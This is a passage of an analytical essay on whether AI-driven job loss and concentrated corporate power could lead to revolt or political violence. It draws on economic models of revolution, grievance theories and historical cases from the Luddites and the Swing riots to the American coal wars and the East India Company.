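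These calculations treat the majority as one person, but Olson's problem of collective action applies to revolts too, because people who stay at home share the gains without the danger. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this problem away, arguing that revolutionary leaders usually offer their followers private rewards and that joining in leaves people no worse off than staying at home. The second assumption is hard to accept once revolts can fail. The constraint is best read as a test of whether the majority as a group would gain from revolt, and it can't predict whether anyone will start one.

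### How AI could change the calculation

AI could push every quantity in the model up or down.

| Quantity | AI could raise it if | AI could lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the rich (*t*) | Profits replace wages | Competition makes AI cheap, or most people own shares in it |
| Output that a revolt destroys (*m*) | Production depends on a few data centres that their owners can disable | Automated factories keep running whoever seizes them |
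| Chance that a revolt succeeds (*p*) | Rebels use AI to organise, hack or fly cheap drones | Surveillance catches organisers early, and machines replace soldiers who might refuse to fire |
| Cost of repression | Automated forces need expensive protection against sabotage, or suppliers refuse to serve | Software does the work of informers, censors and police |
| How often people can threaten revolt | Layoffs come in waves that bring many people together | Strikes stop hurting employers, and surveillance breaks up groups |

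The size of the elite hardly affects the tax needed to prevent revolt. If the richest 5% shrank to a handful of people with the same total income, that tax would fall only from 21% to 20%.

The cost of repression matters far more. Suppose it starts at 25% of income, so the elites prefer to pay the 21% tax, and each poor person has $42,100. AI then cuts the cost of repression to 5%. The elites stop the transfers and rely on surveillance and automated police, and each poor person's income falls by about 40%, to $25,000. There is no fighting in either case, so both countries would count as peaceful in a register of battle deaths.

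Cheap automated repression could therefore reduce open violence while making domination more lasting. This is the model's most important lesson for AI, and it conflicts with the common fear that the worst inequality must produce the worst fighting. It also means a lack of riots would not be good evidence that people had accepted their situation. The danger of large-scale violence should be greater when people have lost a lot but can still hope to win, or when elites wrongly believe that their new methods of control will work.

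### Promises that nobody can enforce

A 21% tax prevents revolt only if people expect it to continue. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so both would usually prefer some settlement to war. One reason they fight anyway is that neither side can hold the other to its promise once power has shifted, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts of power are especially dangerous, because the side losing power does better to fight before it has lost it.

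In Acemoglu's model, power shifts because people are only occasionally organised enough to revolt, and a group that can rarely threaten the elites is harder to buy off than one that often can. Suppose an opportunity to revolt comes on average once in ten years and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the elites make transfers only in the years when revolt threatens, they would have to tax income at 113% in those years to make up for the years without transfers. That is impossible, so people revolt when they get the chance. If the opportunity came every five years on average, a tax of about 77% would be enough to prevent revolt.

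Elites might do better by paying the 21% every year, knowing that people would revolt at the next opportunity if the payments stopped. Keeping this promise would leave them with 60% of national income indefinitely, while breaking it would give them 75% until the next opportunity for revolt and nothing after that. With the same numbers, elites are better off keeping the promise as long as an opportunity comes at least once every 36 years or so. If AI made opportunities rarer than that, elites would gain by breaking the promise, and people could anticipate this.

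Now suppose this is the last year in which a revolt could succeed. The most the elites can offer is complete equality for one year, $100,000 each, after which everyone else goes back to $26,300. Counting later years at the same discount, that offer is worth about $337,000 to a poor person, while a successful revolt is worth $421,000, so no bargain is possible. A bargain is possible if the rebels' chance of success falls more slowly. If it were going to fall from 100% to 90% over the year, elites could keep the peace by raising each poor person's income to $80,000 that year and then continuing to make payments that reflected the power people still had. If it were going to fall below about 85%, even complete equality this year would be too little.

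The argument applies to AI because elites may soon no longer need the cooperation of people they depend on now. Today, warehouse workers can stop deliveries by striking, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Once machines do both jobs, elites would lose nothing by ending a generous basic income they had promised, so the promise would depend on their goodwill. Workers and soldiers who expect this have a reason to act before they lose their leverage.

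However, people can act early without violence. A strike or an election campaign for rights that are hard to reverse would do far less harm than a revolt. The argument also depends on people foreseeing their own decline, and most workers would not have concluded from the job figures up to late 2026 that they were about to become dispensable.

A promise is easier to believe if it is hard to break. Acemoglu and Robinson see the vote as such a promise, because it lets the majority set future taxes. Handing over property can also make a promise more believable. Acemoglu and Robinson cite South Korea, which redistributed half its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments hoped to calm rural unrest, and both stayed relatively undemocratic for decades afterwards. The modern equivalent might be to give every citizen shares in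 AI firms. But a government with an automated police force could confiscate shares as easily as it could stop a monthly payment, so shares would add protection only while courts or armed forces remained outside its control.

Capture can undermine the promise that comes with the vote. In a second model in his lectures, Acemoglu lets a small number of elites spend money on political power. Democracy gives citizens an advantage, but the elites spend just enough more to cancel it. Economic institutions then favour the elites as often as they would under a dictatorship. The elites spend more when more money is at stake, and less when there are more of them, because each is tempted to leave the spending to the others. AI could bring very large gains to very few owners, and in the model those conditions encourage the most spending.

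This result assumes that nothing effectively limits what money can buy. If the law makes political spending less effective in a democracy, elites get their way less often, and democracy can become permanent if citizens' advantage is large enough. Acemoglu cites mixed evidence on actual democracies. They raise more tax than dictatorships, but their inequality is not much lower.

Distrust can also push elites towards force. In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that small concessions may look like weakness and encourage larger demands, leaving elites to choose between repression and full democracy. In a democracy, the majority may be unable to promise credibly that it won't raise taxes later, and elites who fear this may attempt a coup. Owners of AI firms who expected a new government to nationalise their companies would have the same reason to act early as workers who expected to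 lose the power to strike.

### Less to lose, more to gain

People with good jobs have more to lose by rebelling. A worker on $60,000 who spends six months with an armed movement gives up $30,000 in wages, while someone who has been unemployed for two years may give up very little. Economists call this the opportunity cost of rebellion, and they have tested how much it matters mostly with data on farm incomes in poor countries. For the same reason, Acemoglu and Robinson expect revolts and coups to be more common in recessions, when there is less output to disrupt.

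Displacement by AI would differ from a recession, in which wages and profits usually both fall. If AI successfully replaced workers, wages could fall while total output rose, leaving people with less to lose and more to seize. Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó modelled this difference in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (2011). In their model, growth in industries that employ many people reduces conflict by raising wages, while growth in industries that rely mainly on capital increases it by making the spoils more valuable relative to honest work.

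Few industries use as much capital per worker as AI, which under this theory would suggest a high risk of conflict, but the theory works best for wealth that an armed group can hold and sell, such as oil or diamonds. Rebels who seized a data centre would need a reliable electricity supply, skilled engineers and a copy of the model, and would probably lose its customers. A government could much more easily use what it seized, so the argument is more relevant to nationalisation and coups than to insurgency.

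Low incomes can also make revolt harder, because people who spend their days looking for work and food have little money for travel, printing or lawyers. A basic income gives unemployed people something to lose, which should reduce violence if they receive it as a right. But if officials can cut off anyone who attends a protest, the payments become an easy way to repress dissent.

### Relative deprivation and lost status

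Poverty often does not lead to rebellion, and many rebels are not poor. Ted Gurr tried to explain this in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) with the idea of relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The gap opens when prospects fall, as they might for a translator whose fees have collapsed. It can also open when expectations rise and prospects don't, so workers on steady wages may become angrier as they watch the owners of AI firms grow rich. James Davies argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal.

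By this reasoning, a graduate who borrowed money to become a programmer and can't find a programming job may be angrier than someone who has always been poor, even if the graduate earns more working in a shop than that person does. Whom the graduate blames also matters. In 1966 the sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished between people who feel deprived as individuals and those who feel that their whole group is deprived. Individual resentment may lead to depression or a change of career, but people protest collectively only if they believe that others are suffering the same injustice. Reduced hiring makes that belief harder to form than mass layoffs do, since a rejected applicant may conclude that other candidates were better.

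Job loss also costs people status. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, in *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), linked low perceived social standing to support for the radical right, particularly among working-class men. If AI does in seconds what someone spent twenty years learning, that person may lose respect as well as income, and a basic income would not restore the respect. But Gidron and Hall studied voting, which is a peaceful way to seek redress even when the vote is for a radical party, so their work does not show that lost status leads to violence.

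Critics of Gurr objected that grievances are almost always present and so can't explain why violence breaks out in one year and not another. David Snyder and Charles Tilly found in 1972 that hardship did little to explain the timing of collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960, and put more weight on struggles for political power. Relative deprivation may better explain who would sympathise with a movement than whether one forms. To form a movement, people need organisers, money and some hope of success, and discontented members of the elite can often supply all three.

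### Splits among elites

Peter Turchin, who moved from biology to the study of history, argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect wealth or high office than there are positions for them. He calls this elite overproduction. His "elites" include ambitious graduates and minor millionaires as well as the people who hold power. Some of those who fail to win a position turn against the system and offer to lead a population whose living standards have been falling.

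Turchin measures the danger by multiplying the potential for mass mobilisation, competition among elites, and the financial weakness of the state. Mobilisation potential rises when wages fall relative to output per person and when cities have many young adults. Because the three are multiplied, a very low value of one can offset high values of the others, so poverty alone would not produce a high score in a country with a united elite and a solvent government.

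AI could raise all three by holding down wages, blocking the careers of law and business graduates, and shrinking the income-tax base. But if AI firms paid enough tax, the state could become richer and better able to pay for both welfare and police. Splits among elites can also lead to peaceful reform. Acemoglu mentions a theory in which part of the elite benefits from extending the vote because a wider vote reduces wasteful political favours. In this theory, democracy can result from competition within the elite as well as from fear of revolution.

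Turchin's best-known success is a 2010 letter to *Nature* warning that political instability in the United States and Western Europe could peak around 2020. The United States had large riots in 2020 and an attack on its Capitol in January 2021. However, one correct forecast is weak support for a theory that covers centuries, especially since a pandemic the theory did not predict contributed to the unrest. Turchin's search for general laws is also unusual among historians. Robert Darnton wrote in 1999 that most of his fellow historians no longer believed in such laws.

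Another problem is that frustrated elite aspirants are hard to count, whether in medieval France or modern America, and a researcher who already knows when the civil war happened can choose a measure that peaks at the right time. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion and social complexity that Turchin had co-written, after other researchers showed that its result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. The paper did not concern unrest, but similar gaps affect most attempts to measure early societies. Turchin's theory is a good reason to watch for graduates who can't find elite positions and for divisions among the powerful, but it does not justify predicting the date of a revolution.

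### Harm with no identifiable author

None of these theories was designed with AI in mind, but in April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian scholar of political violence, published one that was. According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), he thinks research on AI and terrorism has concentrated on how violent people use the technology and neglected how AI might create the conditions for violence.

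He groups the grievances into three domains:

- **The economic order:** lost work, concentrated wealth, and the burden that data centres place on the places that host them.
- **State and institutional power:** governments that fail to regulate AI or use it for surveillance and killing, and fears that uncontrolled AI will cause a catastrophe.
- **Social and personal life:** loneliness, lost identity, and direct injury, as when a family blames a chatbot for a suicide.

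AI can create a grievance in any of these domains, worsen an existing one, or give people with different complaints a common target. A resident worried about water, an unemployed designer and an opponent of military AI might all object to the same data centre.

Veilleux-Lepage believes that two features of AI make these grievances more dangerous. The first is an "accountability gap". If software refuses a disability claim, the official may blame the software, the supplier may blame the department's settings, and the engineer who trained the model may never have heard of the claimant. With nobody clearly responsible, the claimant may turn their anger on a visible substitute, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a building. The second is the "tempo problem". Courts, unions and welfare systems take years to adapt, so if AI changes people's lives faster than that, lawful redress can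 seem unavailable even where nobody has deliberately blocked it.

People find it easier to organise against a named opponent, so the accountability gap should make mass movements less likely. It may also make individual attacks less predictable, since attackers who can't identify who is responsible could target almost anyone connected with AI. If both effects are real, scattered attacks are more likely than civil war.

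Abrams (2026) uses the framework to connect violence with capture in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. She argues that Americans can no longer tell where the government ends and the technology industry begins, and that some will turn to violence if neither seems to respond to them. The risk depends on what people perceive, so lawful lobbying that changed no policy could still contribute to violence if it convinced people that voting was useless. Abrams also warns about the official response, citing reports that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. Treating lawful opponents as suspects could persuade some of them that peaceful methods don't work, and officials could then use violence by a few as an excuse for more repression.

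Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that he built his theory from historical comparisons and a few early cases, and that he has not tested it on representative data. He doesn't claim to predict when violence will happen or how much there will be. His examples come mainly from North America, Britain and Western Europe, so they may be a poor guide to China, India or the Gulf states. He also says that structural grievances are necessary but not sufficient for the violence he describes. The claim that they are necessary is difficult to test, because the three domains are so broad that almost any attacker's complaint would fit one of them.

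### Why almost nobody attacks

Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to resent AI, but only a handful have attacked anyone over it. If 50 million people in a country shared a grievance and five of them used violence, predicting violence from the grievance would be wrong for 9,999,999 of every 10 million people who held it. The shared grievance would therefore explain very little about why those five became violent.

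Veilleux-Lepage raises this objection himself. He replies that grievance is only the starting point, and that research on radicalisation has to explain why a few people go further. Psychologists such as Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinions from radical action, because most people with extreme views never act on them and some act without holding such views. Joining a violent friend, wanting revenge for a personal wrong or looking for excitement can matter more than ideology. The reply is reasonable, but much of its explanation relies on factors unrelated to AI.

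Rare attacks by individuals are also weak evidence of whether a crowd will form. Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot without seeing anyone else do so, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last person, who needs to see 99 others. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would report a riot in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, even though the two crowds are almost equally angry.

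Granovetter's example makes the small number of attackers less reassuring. Violence can be rare even where many people would join in if others went first, and an observer who knew only the average level of anger could not tell whether they would. The example also suggests that AI surveillance might keep the peace without reducing anyone's anger, by removing the few people willing to go first. A court that gave the first window-breaker's neighbours a fair hearing might also raise their thresholds enough to stop a riot from spreading.

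## Historical cases of machine-breaking and company power

Workers in Britain were smashing machines long before the Luddites. In 1675 weavers in Spitalfields, a poor district of London, spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin calls this the first major recorded case and notes that the largest later waves came in years of financial crisis or depression.

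Many of these attacks had little to do with new technology. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, described them as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers without a union or a strike fund could stop production by wrecking their employer's equipment, which also kept strike-breakers from using it. This sometimes worked, as when miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. Workers mostly tolerated machines that left them no worse off. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815, and coal hewers did not organise against devices that raised their output. Workers broke machines to defend their pay, jobs and independence, either because the machine threatened one of these or because breaking it would hurt an employer they were in dispute with.

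### The Luddites, 1811–16

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began in Nottinghamshire, where merchants owned most of the knitting frames and rented them to people who worked at home. These knitters had few lawful ways to resist pay cuts. Hardly any could vote, and Parliament had banned unions and collective bargaining in 1799. In 1809 it also repealed old laws that had restricted machinery in the woollen trade. The Luddites also tried lawful methods. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* lists petitions, public protests and letters to officials alongside the frame-breaking. A bill to regulate the hosiery trade passed the Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

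On 11 March 1811 an armed band attacked a stocking workshop in Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed frames that made wide cloth for cheap seamed stockings. Over the next eleven months the knitters smashed about a thousand machines, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000, according to The Victorian Web. The frames stood in cottages scattered across many villages, so a small group could break one and escape. Historians disagree about how much this was a revolt against technology. Hobsbawm thought the Midlands knitters were trying to force concessions on wages, not attacking new machinery. The skilled cloth finishers of Yorkshire, who joined in 1812, better fit the popular image of workers fighting new technology, because shearing frames were replacing them.

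The violence worsened as both sides armed, and some manufacturers fortified their mills. William Horsfall, who employed 400 people at a mill in Marsden, had vowed to ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood, according to Executed Today, a blog on the history of executions. In April 1812 Luddites ambushed and killed him. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for Horsfall's murder and most of the others for attacking a mill or raiding houses for weapons and money.

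Hobsbawm points out that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites outnumbered the army that Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* turns this into a claim that Britain was using more soldiers against the Luddites than against Napoleon on the continent, but that was no longer true by 1812. Hobsbawm's comparison is accurate, and it shows how alarmed the government was. The main wave of machine-breaking ended by December 1812, which EBSCO attributes partly to repression and partly to improving trade. Scattered attacks continued, including one on a lace factory in Loughborough in 1816.

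The Luddites had lost income or feared losing it, and Parliament had closed most of their means of redress. But landowners, not mill owners, ran the government, and in the middle of a war they feared revolution and were ready to defend any kind of property. Many small employers sided with the workers. Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any Luddite, though many of these employers must have known who had broken their frames. A state can therefore crush displaced workers even when the firms that displaced them do not control it.

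### The Swing riots, 1830–32

The largest wave of unrest in English history began among farm labourers in Kent in August 1830. Over two years, labourers carried out more than 3,000 attacks in 45 counties, burning barns and haystacks, extorting money, and breaking threshing machines. They signed their threatening letters "Captain Swing". Threshing, the work of beating grain out of its husks, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much grain, and the operators were often women and boys.

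The labourers had no vote and no union. Under the Poor Law, each parish supported its own poor, but a growing population had strained the system. Landowners had also fenced off much of the common land where labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. A bad harvest and a cold winter ahead made matters worse. Griffin notes that in many places farmers had used the machines for decades without any collective resistance, which suggests that the machines alone did not cause the unrest. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth compared the outbreak to a wildfire. He said someone will always start a fire, so one has to ask what conditions let it spread.

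Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared their locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

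That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil rather than heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. Soil type had no clear relationship with population density, spending on the poor or unrest before 1830. The simplest explanation is that farmers on light soil grew more wheat and so used more threshing machines, which led to more riots.

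By this method, each additional recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots, but this overstates the effect of each machine because the records missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had a published advertisement for one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large when the average parish had 0.3.

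The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples. Both results fit the idea that people riot over lost work when they can neither find another job nor fall back on another income.

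Some of the powerful sided with the labourers, or were at least unwilling to fight them. Hobsbawm quotes an official in Wiltshire who reported that farmers had put their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. The government then sent in the army. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out only 19. They also transported about 500 people to Australia. The return of farm work in the spring of 1831 also did much to calm the countryside.

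The riots may have slowed mechanisation for a generation. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019), a discussion-paper version of the study, compared parishes where rioters had broken machines with parishes 32 kilometres away, the average distance from such an attack. The more distant parishes adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853, and had a third more inventors with patents in the ten years after the riots. These results are weaker than the main finding because they rest on distance from a riot rather than on differences in soil, and they do not appear in the published article. If they are right, the labourers lost to the army but still got part of what they wanted, because nearby farmers decided that a machine was not worth the risk.

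### Whether the riots won the vote for anyone

In 1831 at most 3% of England's population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no member of Parliament. The Whig party wanted limited reform and the Tories opposed it. A reform bill passed the Commons in March by 302 votes to 301, too narrow a majority to overcome the House of Lords, so the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election. The election became a referendum on reform and took place a few months after the worst of the Swing riots.

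Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to choose reformers. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After they controlled for earlier election results, patronage, local occupations and other differences, they found that each extra riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The location of the riots also did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them took place, as it would have if rioters had simply lived in Whig areas.

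Aidt and Franck say that this accounts for about half of the Whigs' gain between the two elections, when their share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. That looks too high, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to about 4.5 points, or a third of the gain. Another of their methods uses travelling time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they place the first riots, to isolate the part of the rioting that spread along the roads. It gives an effect about five times as large. If that were right, the Whigs would have lost seats without the riots, which is hard to believe of a party campaigning on a popular bill, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

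None of the other explanations tested, including petitions over slavery and Catholic rights, the cost of poor relief and the harshness of the courts, removed the effect of nearby riots. These checks matter because the Whig government repressed the rioters while it promised reform, and frightened voters might have been rewarding it for the repression.

Even after the election, the Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831. Grey offered his resignation the following May, and unrest broke out again in the industrial towns. The bill passed only after the king agreed to create enough new lords to force it through. Democratic Audit reports that Aidt, Franck and colleagues also found that threats of revolution led to reform in Africa.

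The people who had rioted gained almost nothing from the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to men with enough property and enlarged the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher by trying to confine it to workhouses. In the model behind the revolution constraint, elites make concessions to the majority that threatens them. In 1832 they made concessions to the middle classes, who might otherwise have led a revolt. Displaced workers today could likewise frighten a government into reforms that benefit someone else.

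### Company rule in the American coalfields

Unlike the Luddites and the Swing labourers, American coal miners faced companies that controlled local government. In southern Colorado and southern West Virginia early in the twentieth century, many miners lived in company houses, shopped at company stores and saw company doctors. An employer could evict a family as soon as the father joined a union. Companies also paid private guards, and local sheriffs swore in many of them as deputies.

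In Colorado, companies captured both state and county government. In 1902 the state's voters approved an eight-hour day for miners by almost three to one. Mining and smelting companies lobbied against it, and the legislature adjourned the next year without enacting it. In Huerfano County, several polling districts lay on fenced company land, and the companies kept opposing campaigners out. The sheriff, Jefferson Farr, deputised hundreds of company guards.

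More than 10,000 Colorado miners went on strike in September 1913. The largest employer was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled. The miners wanted higher pay and recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers. They also demanded an eight-hour day, the right to shop where they liked and the right to elect the man who weighed their coal. Colorado law already entitled them to several of these. The companies evicted the strikers, who moved with their families into tents that the union supplied. The largest camp, at Ludlow, housed about 1,200 people. Guards from the Baldwin-Felts detective agency drove past the camps in an armoured car with a machine gun, and both sides killed people.

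The governor sent in the National Guard in October. At first many strikers welcomed it as a neutral force. But Colorado could not afford to keep it in the field, so the coal companies helped to pay. By April 1914 mine guards and other company employees had joined the units that remained. On 20 April those units fought the strikers at Ludlow for most of a day, and the camp burned down. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a pit dug for shelter under a tent. About 20 people died in all.

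Miners then attacked mines and guards along a front of about 40 miles. The fighting stopped after ten days, when President Woodrow Wilson sent federal troops to disarm both sides. Historians commonly estimate that about 75 people died over the whole strike. The union ran out of money and ended the strike in December without winning recognition. Prosecutors charged hundreds of miners, while military courts acquitted the guardsmen of serious crimes. Some redress came in 1916, when the Colorado Supreme Court threw out the votes from the closed polling districts in Huerfano County and removed Farr from office.

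The violence grew larger in West Virginia. In a 1917 case from that state, the US Supreme Court had ruled that an employer could make workers promise not to join a union and could stop organisers from persuading them to break the promise. When miners in Mingo County joined anyway in 1920, the companies sent Baldwin-Felts agents to evict them. On 19 May, Sid Hatfield, the police chief of the town of Matewan, confronted the agents, backed by the mayor and a group of armed miners. Seven agents, the mayor and two miners died in the gunfight. A jury acquitted Hatfield, which made him a hero to the miners. On 1 August 1921 he went unarmed to a courthouse in a neighbouring county to answer another charge. Baldwin-Felts agents shot him dead on the courthouse steps, and no one was convicted of killing him.

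Later that month about 10,000 armed miners set out for Mingo County to free imprisoned strikers and end martial law there. Their route crossed Logan County, where coal operators paid the wages of Sheriff Don Chafin's deputies. Chafin gathered some 3,000 men on the ridge of Blair Mountain. They fought the miners for several days with rifles and machine guns, and hired private planes to drop home-made bombs. Estimates of the dead range from fewer than 20 to more than 100. President Warren Harding then sent about 2,000 soldiers. Many of the miners had served in the First World War and said they had no quarrel with the army. Most of the miners went home or surrendered without firing at the soldiers. The state charged hundreds with murder or treason but convicted very few. The union lost most of its West Virginia members during the 1920s.

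These conflicts resemble the feared sequence of government capture, blocked redress and violence more closely than the English riots do. Miners had tried voting, legal action and strikes, and companies had obstructed all three. The killings at Ludlow and on the courthouse steps then convinced thousands of people at once that peaceful methods would no longer work. But the miners were fighting over pay, safety and the right to organise. They had not lost their jobs to machines, so these conflicts don't show whether displacement would have led to the same result.

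The level of government that the companies had captured also mattered. They dominated counties and strongly influenced two state capitals, but they did not command the US Army. Both wars ended quickly once the Army arrived, which neither side thought it could defeat and which the miners did not see as a company force. Even the largest armed labour uprising in American history fell far short of the usual threshold for a civil war. It might have lasted much longer if the coal companies had also controlled Washington, or if the miners had believed that they did.

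### A company with its own army

The English East India Company went further than any coal company. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. After its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it installed rulers in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there and in neighbouring provinces. In 1803 its army had an estimated 200,000 to 260,000 men, most of them Indians. The people it taxed had no vote in the company or in Parliament, and it kept collecting taxes through a famine around 1770 in which millions may have died.

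In Britain, the East India Company had the kind of influence that theories of capture describe. Members of Parliament owned its shares, men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the Commons, and from 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. Debt weakened the company. In 1772 it could not pay what it owed and had to ask the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, and in return limited its dividends and set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. An Act of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833.

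The East India Company was still governing India on Britain's behalf in 1857, when much of its largest army mutinied. The soldiers' complaints included their terms of service, the annexation of the kingdom of Awadh, where many had family, and a rumour that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat. British forces put the rebellion down with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's army and territories to the Crown.

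A state can therefore take back power from a company with one of the world's largest armies, but in this case it took Britain 85 years from its first serious intervention. The company depended on London for its charter, loans and naval protection, and its army was thousands of miles from Parliament. A government might have similar leverage over an AI firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars and needed a rescue. The change of control did little for the people of India, who could not elect the government that took over from the shareholders.

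### Displacement without revolt

Far larger losses of work have passed with little violence. Agriculture employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, and tractors and harvesters caused much of that decline. Farmers did sometimes use force, as when crowds in Iowa stopped foreclosure sales in the early 1930s, but they were angry mainly about debt and low prices rather than machinery. The decline averaged less than half a percentage point a year. Many farmers' children never took up farming, and factories and offices were hiring for most of the century.

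Cotton is a harder test because many of the workers had almost no redress. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Many of the pickers and sharecroppers they replaced were Black Southerners, whom state governments had kept from voting. No rural uprising followed, but these workers could leave. About five million Black people left the South between 1940 and 1970, some pushed out by machines and many drawn by better wages and an escape from segregation. Some of the anger may have moved with them, since several of the cities where they settled had riots in the 1960s.

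Telephone operators show what happens when a company automates a job gradually. Around 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators could defend themselves by striking, as those in New England did in 1919, winning a pay rise within a week. Over the next two decades, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches across more than half of its network, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city changed over. Later groups of young women found other work, such as office or restaurant jobs, and were about as likely to be employed as before. But ten years after the change, existing operators were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid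 occupations.

Caprettini and Voth contrast telephone operators with threshers. Switchboard automation was gradual and affected a small part of the workforce, whereas threshing machines took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Operators also tended to be young and leave within a few years, so the telephone company could shrink its staff partly by not replacing them. This resembles the reduced hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI today, and it suggests that people can suffer real losses without resisting collectively.

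The coalfields that had gone to war over the right to organise later lost most of their mining jobs fairly quietly. The number of American soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to about 170,000 in 1960, as companies brought in loading machines and customers switched to oil and gas. Many mining towns in West Virginia never recovered. There was some violence, especially in eastern Kentucky, but nothing like Blair Mountain. By then miners had a recognised union, which had agreed to the machines in return for higher wages and a fund for pensions and health care, and many of those who lost their jobs moved to cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. This is only one region, but the contrast suggests that the risk of violence depends more on whether workers can get redress and move elsewhere than on how many jobs are lost.

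### Reform after the Gilded Age

The United States also managed to weaken companies that had great influence over its government. In the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth after about 1870, railway, oil and steel companies made a few men enormously rich. State legislatures chose US senators, so a company that could sway a legislature could help pick a senator. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, refined about 90% of the country's oil around 1880.

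Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act, a law against monopolies, in 1890. At first it did little to restrain big companies, and federal courts soon used it against strikes. Enforcement became serious after 1900, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. Congress banned corporate donations to federal election campaigns in 1907. Constitutional amendments in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly.

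Miners in southern West Virginia tried to win the right to organise by force in 1921 and failed. In 1932 Congress stopped employers from enforcing workers' promises not to join a union. The miners joined the union in large numbers within months of a 1933 federal law on the right to organise. In 1935, when the Depression had already discredited many business leaders, Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise.

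Voters, journalists and ambitious politicians achieved most of these reforms, which is good evidence that elections can reverse capture. But about 100 people died in the railway strikes of 1877 alone, and fear of more such conflict was one reason some politicians and employers accepted reform. Nobody can separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the fear. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large companies shaped much of the new regulation to suit themselves, so some of the reform may have been another form of capture. Rockefeller grew richer after the break-up of Standard Oil, as shares in the new companies rose.

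The right to organise came 45 years after the Sherman Act, a gap longer than most working lives. If AI displaced workers within a decade, reform at that speed would come too late to help them.

### How far these cases apply to AI

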